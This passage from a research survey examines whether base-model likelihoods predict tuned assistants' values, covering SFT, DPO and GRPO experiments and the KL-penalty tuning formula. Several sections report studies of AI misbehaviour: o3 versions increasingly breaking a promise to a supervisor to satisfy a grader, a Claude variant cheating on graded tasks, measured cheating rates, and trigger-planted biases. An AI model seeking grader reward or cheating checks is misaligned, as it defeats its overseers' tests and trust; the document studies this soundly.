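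On questions whose paraphrases had been in the training data, every method exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model agreed with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it matched either group. Counting only the top answer can itself exaggerate an imbalance, because a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.7 will then choose it every time. But the exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. It was weakest when GRPO came last, and the tuning method affected it more than the base model did.

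On questions outside the training data, the models also moved towards the group with more examples, but not as far. They shifted mainly as the mixture changed between 30% and 70%, and more one-sided data had little further effect. Perhaps pretraining limited the shift, or a few hundred survey questions were too few to infer what a group thinks about other subjects. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

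After SFT on evenly mixed data, most models agreed about equally with both groups. If the base models leaned strongly toward one group, SFT removed most of that lean. But nobody knows how the base models leaned, because they mostly picked whichever option came first, so Liu and colleagues could not score their opinions.

A dataset can pass on an opinion without mentioning it. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues collected answers to ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, from tuned models with opposite leanings, then trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller model leaned the same way as the model that had supplied its training answers. This supports the view that tuning data determine what a model expresses, but it also means that a forecaster can't simply read the data to find out which opinions they will pass on.

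### Changing a preference that is already there

Liu and colleagues next tried to remove preferences. They used SFT to produce eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and then tuned each again on every mixture. A second round of SFT brought all of them to equal agreement when the new data were close to evenly mixed, as the loss formula would suggest. With DPO, evenly mixed data left the models near where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach equal agreement. When the further tuning included GRPO, some models did not return to equal agreement on any mixture.

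In the experiment, one round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) created the preferences that a later round removed. It therefore directly measures how well the effects of one round of tuning survive another, and doesn't establish that SFT wipes out what pretraining taught. A few thousand survey examples may leave preferences that are easier to remove than those learned in a pretraining run, where the same opinions appear in many contexts.

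Even training on these preferences may not fully erase the effects of earlier training. Liu and colleagues partly undid the last stage by scaling down its changes to the model's parameters. Among two-stage models that had ended up agreeing with Democrats, 59% of the relevant answers flipped to the Republican position if the first stage had favoured Republicans, but only 1% if it had also favoured Democrats. Models with the same measured opinions can therefore differ in how easily those opinions change, much as Huang, Chen and Dong found for safety training.

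Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, compared base and tuned models more directly. For each of 15 values, including honesty, curiosity and deception, they searched existing preference data for pairs in which only one answer expressed the value, marked that answer as the better one, and trained a separate model with DPO. Each model then wrote about political issues, and another model listed the values in the text. The table gives the average percentage of texts that expressed the intended value, with and without a prompt instruction to express it.

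| Starting model | No change | Instruction only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B, after SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B, fully tuned | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, fully tuned | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

DPO alone had a clear effect only on the base models. Earlier tuning may have already fixed the values of the other models, which would fit Bhatia and colleagues' finding that standard preference data change little after SFT. In the tuned models, an instruction had a much larger effect than training. Anyone forecasting an assistant's values would therefore also want to know its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before each conversation.

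Earlier tuning also seemed to block some values. After training for deception, base models expressed deception more than any other value, but SFT and fully tuned models most often expressed transparency and accountability. Training for one value often led models to express others too, such as innovation with creativity and fairness with justice. Training for empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more harmful requests, while training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence or deception. Training for any of the 15 values made models more likely to validate the user's feelings. The labels behind these results are noisy, though. Human annotators found the intended value in about 77% of the sampled answers overall, but in only 38% of those labelled as empathetic.

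### Long reinforcement learning

These experiments used much less training than a leading developer would. Enough reinforcement learning might produce values that have little to do with either the base model or the SFT examples.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied one such run in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They had access to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. An automated grader scored the model's work, and they asked whether the model was learning to do what the grader rewards even when users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect in ordinary use, because a model that seeks the grader's reward and one that tries to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

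The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

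| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so it wasn't simply becoming more responsive to everything it had read.

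This is probably the best evidence that tuning can add a value that the base model's likelihoods would not reveal. A base model can write about a student who cares only about marks, but a forecaster can't infer from this that the assistant will come to resemble that student. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared stages of reinforcement learning with each other, not with o3's base model, and tested only coding environments, where they expected the effect to be strongest.

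Results from Anthropic suggest that the effect of tuning depends heavily on the setting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst reinforcement learning environments they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the normal version elsewhere, and still refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do what it otherwise refused by telling it in a prompt that it would be graded and making the grader visible. This might help explain why reinforcement learning appeared to change Olmo so little, since a test based on users' requests for advice could miss a change that appears only in graded work.

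Released assistants receive further training, and some now cheat rarely. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while models from several other developers had rates above 10%. A low rate is a good sign about behaviour but doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model would also avoid cheating if it predicted that the grader would penalise it.

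Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader checks helps in nearly all tasks, whereas a habit such as writing thorough tests helps only in some. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by roughly the same factor. If real training works like this, a low initial likelihood is poor evidence that a trait will stay rare.

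The starting point still matters in these models, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how GRPO changes a behaviour's weight with each batch of training:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here Δθ is the change in the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, π is the fraction of the model's answers that show the behaviour, and Ā is how far those answers score above the group's average, in standardised units. The constant κη depends on the training recipe. Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user and score 0.5 above average, while 1% exploit a flaw in the grader and score 2 above average. Then Δθ is 0.10κη for flattery and 0.02κη for the exploit. The exploit scores four times as far above average, but its weight initially grows more slowly because the model rarely produces it. Δθ is zero for a behaviour that never appears in the model's answers.

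Beam's developers report that the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) predicts behaviours relevant to alignment, but that reinforcement learning can greatly change how often they occur. Combining the starting frequency with the reward advantage gave better forecasts than the starting frequency alone. The developers fitted the forecast's constant to one run and reused it in others, and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs. This forecast is more useful than what either side of the dispute usually offers, although it starts from the model after SFT rather than the base model.

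### What the tuning data act on

A defender of the selection view can accept most of this and reply that tuning data affect a model only through what it already represents. For example, in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, researchers trained Olmo on buggy code, and some of its safety-related values fell. A separate model that summarised the meaning of the training text could not predict this, because the text was only about programming. Olmo's own internal activity on the same data predicted it moderately well. The researchers conclude that a good forecasting method should use what the model has already learned, which fits the persona account of why insecure code can change a model's character.

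The same data can also have different effects on different starting models. In one of the Olmo experiments, researchers tuned a model on preference pairs whose chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe because even the chosen answers were much less safe than what it would have written itself. Someone who looked only at which answers the raters preferred would have expected the model to become safer.

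The values that Arora and colleagues tried to induce also appeared at very different rates. Models trained at the default setting and given an instruction expressed justice in about 50% of their texts after training on 3,590 pairs, but curiosity in only 14% after 15,758 pairs. If the data alone decided the outcome, we would expect the larger dataset to have more effect. Part of the gap may come from the test, since essays about political issues give a model more chances to mention justice than to show curiosity.

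Good behaviour can also spread beyond the tuning data. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a study that added a small share of conversations about traits such as truthfulness and fairness to reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced problems such as deception in other areas. The developer chose the traits, which fits the tuning view, but something the model had already learned presumably connected honesty about medicine with honesty elsewhere.

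This reply gives pretraining a real role, but base likelihoods could still be poor predictors of which answer an assistant will favour. A model may represent justice well enough to learn it quickly from a few thousand pairs and still rarely mention it before tuning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a more direct link, in which strategies that are common at the start of reinforcement learning are reinforced more often and become more common still. But that starting point reflects both pretraining and later stages, including SFT, and the SFT data may have come from another assistant. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models tuned on WildChat became neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers. If so, GPT-3.5's answers would have predicted the new assistant's stance on immigration better than the base model's likelihoods.

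## The view that text likelihoods are not values

The two views above disagree about how much of a base model survives tuning. A third view is that the model's likelihoods were never values. A pollster who expects 60% of a town to vote for a candidate may not support that candidate. Likewise, a base model that gives "Love" a probability of 0.06 is predicting what people write after the question about the greatest thing ever. That prediction could be excellent whether or not the model favours anything.

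### Predicting a character and being one

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an actress who becomes very good at predicting what each drunk in a particular bar will do, while staying sober herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would favour sobriety, because getting drunk would make her start confusing the drunks with one another. People do sometimes predict anger by letting themselves get a little angry, but this works because one human brain is a good template for another. A language model doesn't start out resembling a human brain in this way, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to find some other way of predicting angry people.

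Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, drew a similar distinction between making a mistake and predicting one. Anyone can invent a string of nonsense words, but a system would have to know a lot about the speaker to give the last word a 20% chance in advance. He infers that the training task is harder than being a person, and that models that do well at it probably don't think as people do. A commenter objected that the argument is about the training task, while the title is about what the trained models are. The objection seems right, since a difficult task can have many solutions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that someone who knows only that a model learned from a prediction task can't say how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

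Still, the point about villains is convincing. To predict a crime novel well, a base model must give high probabilities to the poisoner's lines as well as the detective's, so we can't infer from those probabilities which of them it resembles. The point is weaker against forecasts of expressed values, which testers judge from output. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the actress could act out her predictions of one particular drunk. If a theatre cast her as Carol for a long run, her predictions about Carol would be an excellent guide to what the audience sees. They also imagine an assistant that acts kindly and expresses beautiful sentiments, and their only complaint is that the kindness wouldn't be real.

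Critics disagree about whether anything lies behind the characters a language model plays, which could matter when something other than the role drives the behaviour. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, build on the pseudonymous writer janus's description of a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, so users who coax a chatbot into making threats have found another character, not a "true authentic voice". Yudkowsky and Soares think there is something there, unknown and not very human. If they are right, base likelihoods could predict an assistant's answers for a long time and then fail. The likelihoods can't settle the disagreement, because a perfect simulator would produce the same text as something else that played the characters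 perfectly.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models but warn that tuning may start to break down the distinction between simulator and character. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* takes the opposite position. It says that if developers punish a model for simulating bad characters, the model simulates good ones, and that ChatGPT just simulates the same helpful assistant every time. Marks and colleagues' coin-toss experiment fits the warning better, since a tuned model's preferences affected how it completed the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

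### A model with many speakers

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to illustrate a further difficulty. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to keep its answers consistent with earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. They think the same happens with characters. At any point, a base model has a weighted range of speakers that fit the text so far, and each new sentence narrows the range. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) likewise warns against treating a chatbot as playing one well-defined character, fixed when the conversation begins.

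In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of invented authors. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without author labels. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. He could identify the author type from the network's internal activity at an article's fifth token 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

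The network had learned what each type of author believed without having a consistent set of beliefs of its own. Andreas concludes that if a model's training text comes from people who disagree, its beliefs exist only for the individuals it is modelling in a given context. He doesn't think real models infer their authors so cleanly, but he describes a similar result with real text. Researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. They could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing the neuron's value. The neuron represents a reviewer's opinion, so it would be odd to conclude that the network likes or dislikes the product.

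In such a model, the probability of endorsing a claim is an average over speakers:

P(endorses | prompt) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) × P(endorses | speaker)

Suppose only two people could be writing, a sheep farmer who endorses the claim "Eating meat is wrong" 5% of the time and an animal rights campaigner who endorses it 95% of the time. They are equally common in the training text. The farmer is nine times as likely as the campaigner to write a prompt that begins "I was up at four with the lambs", and the campaigner is nine times as likely as the farmer to write one that begins "I handed out leaflets until dark".

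| Evidence in the prompt | Weight of farmer | Weight of campaigner | Probability of endorsing the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Lambs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Leaflets | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

The model's answer reverses, although neither speaker has changed their mind. The probability of 0.50 in the first row is an average over two speakers with opposite views, neither of whom is undecided. A tester could distinguish this mixture from a single undecided speaker by adding a second, closely related claim to the same text. If each speaker endorses it at the same rate as the first, independently of their first answer, the model will endorse both with probability 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05², or about 0.45. An undecided speaker who answered each at random would endorse both only 25% of the time. The difference matters for forecasting, because tuning that selects the campaigner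 would raise the rate of endorsing the first claim from 50% to 95%, and tuning that selects the farmer would lower it to 5%.

Leaving out evidence about the speaker doesn't give a neutral result either. A commenter on *the void* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, remarks that a base model represents people wildly disproportionately, with someone who posts every day counting for much more than someone who never writes anything down.

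A forecaster can get around part of this problem by measuring likelihoods within a conversation with the Assistant, as the persona account suggests. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* notes that developers also need such a prompt, so that the rewards and punishments of tuning have a character to work on. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that most of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants either were chosen by people early on or arose when models filled in details nobody had specified. Base likelihoods should be most useful for predicting the second kind, since they describe how the model would fill in the details.

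### Frequency, length and phrasing

Even when the speaker is known, the likelihood of a statement depends on more than whether that person endorses it. People presumably write "I hate Mondays" far more often than "Slavery was wrong", though many more would defend the second statement if asked. Wide agreement can make a statement rarer, because people have little reason to say what nobody disputes.

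Linguists have the same trouble with grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as a combination of how likely someone is to want to convey a message and how likely they are to put it in that form:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the sentence, m is a possible message, and g records whether the writer follows the grammar or makes an error. The sum runs over all combinations of m and g. A good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are grammatical, because writers mention some man more often than someone called Cordelia. The message can even outweigh the grammar. GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because writers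 on Earth rarely need the plural. In the same way, a sentiment that people often write could get a higher probability than one that more people hold.

Researchers can correct for some of this. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) cites earlier work in which a sentence's length and the frequency of its words did not affect how acceptable people found it, although both affect its likelihood. One correction subtracts the logarithm of each word's overall frequency from its log probability and averages the results over the sentence. Suppose "Love" makes up 0.03% of all words in ordinary text and "Freedom" 0.005%. After the question about the greatest thing ever, the base model's probability of 0.06 for "Love" is 200 times the word's usual frequency, and its 0.02 for "Freedom" is 400 times. The corrected scores are 5.30 for "Love" and 5.99 for "Freedom",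 which reverses their order.

A tester who wants to know what a speaker cares about may prefer the corrected scores. But a tuned assistant presumably also uses common words more readily than rare ones, so correcting for frequency could make forecasts of its answers less accurate. The best correction also varies, since the one described here did best in the earlier work on acceptability but performed poorly with the models in the 2019 paper.

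Another problem is that the probability of one sentiment can be split among several wordings. Suppose a base model, asked what matters most in a friend, gives "Honesty" a probability of 0.10, "Kindness" 0.06, "Being kind" 0.05 and "Compassion" 0.04. "Honesty" is the likeliest answer, but the three versions of kindness total 0.15. If tuning taught the model to answer in single nouns, "Kindness" might overtake "Honesty" without any change in the model's overall leaning. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by treating "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as separate messages. Anyone testing for values has to group such wordings and decide whether, for instance, compassion is the same value as kindness.

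### Predicting values without being values

Law raises the actor objection himself in his Cosmos Institute essay and replies that a simulator trained on the full range of human moral life has absorbed the structure that makes tuning work. But the same training taught the model to play villains, so his reply explains why developers can produce a model with good values without predicting that they will.

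*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* challenges the assumption that a system built for prediction can't have values. It argues that stressing next-token prediction confuses levels of description. At the level where a language model predicts tokens, people predict their next sensory input, and people have values. If this is right, the training task doesn't prove that a base model lacks values. But the comparison also counts against inferring values from likelihoods, since we don't infer what people care about from what they expect to see next.

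A more modest reply is that likelihoods aren't values but could still help predict an assistant's later answers, if the two have a stable relationship. A barometer helps predict rain in the same way, because falling pressure often comes first. These predictions would be useful even if an assistant is only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues note that an assistant with access to email or a bank account could do real harm by role-playing an instinct for survival.

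The work on grammar shows that an indirect measure can be informative. Hu and colleagues used about 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Each pair had one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and in most pairs the two differed only slightly. In the English pairs, base models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Differences in log probability within pairs also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with the best correction for length or frequency.

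Matching works less well for values than for grammar. The sentences in a grammar pair give nearly the same message in different forms, but changing the value a sentence expresses changes its message. "You should take the safer job" and "You should take the riskier job" match in length and structure, yet their likelihoods still depend on how many people would give that advice and how often they write it down. Hu and colleagues could also compare their scores with people's judgments. The equivalent check for a forecast of an assistant's values is to tune the model and see what it answers.

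Even if likelihoods can predict a tuned model's values without being values themselves, the objection still rules out several ways of using them. A tester can't treat a single likelihood as the base model's own opinion, or an average over many prompts as a personality that tuning must overcome. Ranking values by the raw likelihoods of sentences that also differ in other ways is unreliable too. A high probability for kind answers also doesn't show that an assistant has a motive to be kind that would persist outside its role.

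Comparing two base models on the same prompt and answers is safer in one respect, because neither model gains from a difference in wording and the effects of common words should largely cancel out. But the models may still assign different probabilities to who is speaking. Suppose one base model gives the farmer a weight of 0.9 and the other gives both speakers equal weight, while each speaker endorses the claim about meat at the same rate in both models. The models start at 14% and 50% endorsement, but tuning that fully selects the campaigner takes both to 95%. If the models instead differed in how often the campaigner endorses the claim, that difference would remain after the same tuning.

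## What the formula for preference tuning implies

In one idealised case, we can calculate exactly how much of a model's leaning survives preference tuning. The developer gives every possible answer a fixed reward, adds a KL penalty with weight β for departing from the reference model, and trains until no further improvement is possible. The tuned model's odds between two answers are then the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on β and the difference between the two rewards. How well base likelihoods predict an assistant's answers depends on the size of that factor and on how closely real tuning resembles the ideal case.

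### Deriving the formula

For a prompt x and a possible answer y, let P_ref(y | x) be the reference model's probability, P(y | x) the probability under the model in training, and r(x, y) the reward. Training in the ideal case maximises

Σ P(y | x) × r(x, y) − (1/β) × Σ P(y | x) × ln [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

Both sums run over all possible answers. The first is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows when the model in training gives high probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The developer chooses the tilt strength β, which is a positive number, and a larger β weakens the KL penalty.

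Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the solution in a few steps. Multiplying everything by −β turns the maximum into a minimum and allows the two sums to be combined:

Σ P(y | x) × ln [P(y | x) / (P_ref(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)))]

This would be another KL divergence if the terms P_ref × e^(βr) added up to 1 over all answers. They add up to some other number, Z(x). Dividing them by Z(x) makes them proper probabilities and leaves over a term, −ln Z(x), that training can't affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

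P_tuned(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

In words, tuning multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Papers define β differently. Christian and colleagues write the formula as above, as do Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Rafailov and colleagues, like many others, use β for the weight of the penalty, so their formula has e^(r/β). Their default β of 0.1 corresponds to a tilt strength of 10 in the formula above.

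Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and e^(βr) as the evidence. Removing the penalty amounts to letting β grow without limit. They show that the ideal model then puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

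### The odds between two answers

For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

ln [P_tuned(A) / P_tuned(B)] = ln [P_ref(A) / P_ref(B)] + β × [r(A) − r(B)]

The new log-odds between two answers equal the old log-odds plus β times the difference in their rewards. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 20% and answer B 5%. A is favored 4 to 1, so the log-odds of A over B are 1.386. If β = 2 and B's reward is 0.5 higher than A's, the log-odds fall by 1 to 0.386, and A is still favored 1.47 to 1. If B's reward is 1 higher, they fall by 2 to −0.614, and B is favored 1.85 to 1. The two answers are equally likely when B's reward is 0.693 higher.

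The remaining 75% of the probability doesn't affect these odds, but it can affect what the assistant says. Suppose B's reward is still 1 higher than A's, a third answer, C, starts at 1% with a reward 3 higher than A's, and everything else has the same reward as A. Tuning multiplies C's weight by about 400, so C ends up with 75% of the probability, B with 7% and A with 4%. Someone who predicted that B would overtake A would be right, but wouldn't have predicted that the assistant would usually answer C.

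*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses the same identity to explain why behaviour can seem to change suddenly. If B's advantage is 1 and B starts with 20% of the combined probability of A and B, its share rises to 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3. The log-odds move by the same amount at each step, but a tester who recorded only the more likely of the two would see no change at β = 1 and a switch from A to B at β = 2.

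Rewards have no natural unit, so the table uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert them into raters' choices. It shows the percentage of raters who must prefer B for tuning to make the two answers equally likely, assuming that the reward reproduces the raters' choices exactly.

| Tilt strength β | A starts 4 to 1 ahead | A starts 99 to 1 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | 67% | 91% |
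| 10 | 53% | 61% |

At the default strength in the DPO paper, a slim majority of raters favoring one answer is enough to overturn reference odds of 4 to 1 against it. If the raters split evenly, the reward difference is zero and the tuned model keeps the reference odds at any strength. The reference odds therefore matter most when the two answers have similar rewards. This could be common for opinions, since Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a standard preference pair usually take the same stance.

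*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the surviving odds as a defect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B, β is 1, and the reference model favours A by 4 to 1. The tuned model will still choose A over B 73% of the time. A better reward model wouldn't help, because the reward in this example already fits the raters' preferences exactly. At β = 1, the tuned model matches the raters only if the reference model was neutral between the answers. But the same bias makes the reference model's likelihoods useful for forecasting what the tuned model will choose.

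Under the identity, the three kinds of forecast require different information. Predicting which answer the tuned model will favour requires both the reference odds and the reward difference. Predicting how tuning will change the log-odds requires only β and the reward difference, not the reference odds. Predicting which of two models will lean further towards A doesn't require knowing the reward if both models have the same reward and β, because the reward term cancels and tuning leaves the gap between their log-odds unchanged. That condition is hard to meet, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model, and two reward models trained on the same comparisons can still differ.

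### A reward for every outcome

The formula also works backwards. Given a model before and after tuning, the reward that would account for the change is

r(x, y) = (1/β) × ln [P_tuned(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + c(x)

Here c(x) can be any number that is the same for all answers to the prompt, since adding it changes neither the raters' predicted choices nor the ideal model. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where c(x) cancels, which lets them train a language model directly on preference pairs. Christian and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, any model is the tuned version of any other for some implicit reward. The main condition is that the starting model gives some probability to everything the other model might write. They use a weighted form of the ratio in the expression to compare Llama with Gemma.

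This generality makes the formula hard to test. Suppose a base model favours "Love" over "Freedom" by 3 to 1, and its assistant favours "Freedom" by 9 to 1. At β = 1, a reward advantage of 3.30 for "Freedom" accounts for the change. If the assistant had instead favoured "Love" by 9 to 1, an advantage of 1.10 for "Love" would have accounted for that. The formula makes a prediction only when the forecaster knows β and the reward difference in advance, for example from a reward model's scores.

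Li and Liu also work out an implied reward for supervised fine-tuning. In the earlier example, 70% of the training examples answered "Freedom", and SFT brought every base model to that figure. A base model that started at 3 to 1 for "Love" needs an implied reward advantage of 1.95 for "Freedom" to reach 70%, again at β = 1. One that started at 3 to 1 for "Freedom" needs −0.25, because its odds of answering "Freedom" have to fall slightly. The same examples therefore correspond to two different rewards, and the difference between them exactly cancels the difference between the base models. Li and Liu caution that real SFT fits the examples without constructing such a reward.

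### The choice of reference model

Base likelihoods enter the formula only through the reference model. Two recent textbooks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), say this is often or usually the model after SFT. When Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for a dataset, they made one by training on the preferred answers. So even in the ideal case, preference tuning starts from the odds SFT produced, and a forecaster would do better to measure likelihoods after SFT.

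Plain SFT has no penalty for moving away from the base model, but developers can add one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) added a KL penalty to SFT to test the hypothesis that such a penalty explained why DPO preserved a model's existing knowledge better. The models were being trained to show social biases in response to a trigger. The penalty made no measurable difference to what they retained. It did seem to help the biases take hold, though the numbers are very small. The age bias took hold in 3 of 12 training configurations with the penalty and 1 of 12 without it, and the race bias in 3 of 6 with it and 1 of 6 without it.

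The reference can also change during tuning. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), it is the SFT model in the first round and the previously tuned model in later ones, so each round adds its own reward term to the log-odds. With β = 2 and a reward advantage of 0.5 for B, the odds of A over B fall from 4 to 1.47 after one round, 0.54 after two and 0.20 after three. In the ideal case, three rounds at β = 2 would have the same effect as one round at β = 6. A modest reward difference can therefore overturn a large initial lead if developers keep resetting the reference.

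*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared such resets with a fixed reference and a penalty that weakened on a schedule. The schedule was chosen to give both methods the same ideal result in every round, so they would have tied if training had reached it. Resetting the reference worked better, which means the outcome must also depend on the path training takes.

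### The penalty in current practice

Many developers no longer use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice and reports that this caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero because it discourages new ways of reasoning, but accepts that it stabilises ordinary RLHF. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) links the penalty's usefulness to the source of the reward. A learned reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers, so letting the tuned model stray far from them is risky, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer however it was produced. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model but does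 not correct the flaws.

Other developers have kept the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. DeepSeek also trains reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single stage, so a single β may not describe the whole run. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse, but these models were trained from scratch and the penalty pulled them towards a recent copy of themselves.

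The way a developer codes the KL penalty also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that one way of estimating the penalty gives biased updates and worse results than the unbiased alternatives. A training run can therefore include a KL penalty without optimizing the objective that the formula is derived from.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for tuning a model in stages, used a penalty weight of 0.001 when training its model to search the web, with the model at the start of that stage as the reference. Taken literally, this is a tilt strength of 1,000. If the reference model favored one answer over another by 4 to 1, a reward advantage of 0.0014 for the other answer would erase that lead, on a scale where a fully correct answer earns 1. The formula therefore suggests that the reference odds should have almost no influence wherever the rewards differ. But the run lasted only 40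 steps, and the penalty still had a visible effect. The model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, rose from 0.72 to 0.94 with the penalty, compared with 1.12 without it.

When training stops this early, the reference odds may persist mainly because they had little time to change. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the KL divergence reaches a chosen level. Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, yet Sun, Conmy and Engels found that this stage changed the model's values least. Setting the penalty to zero in the formula would wrongly suggest that the earlier odds no longer mattered.

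Tuning can miss the ideal target even with a penalty and a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using an automatic classifier as the true reward. DPO and PPO have the same ideal target, but DPO got more reward at any given distance from the reference model, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly.

### Effects on answers that nobody compared

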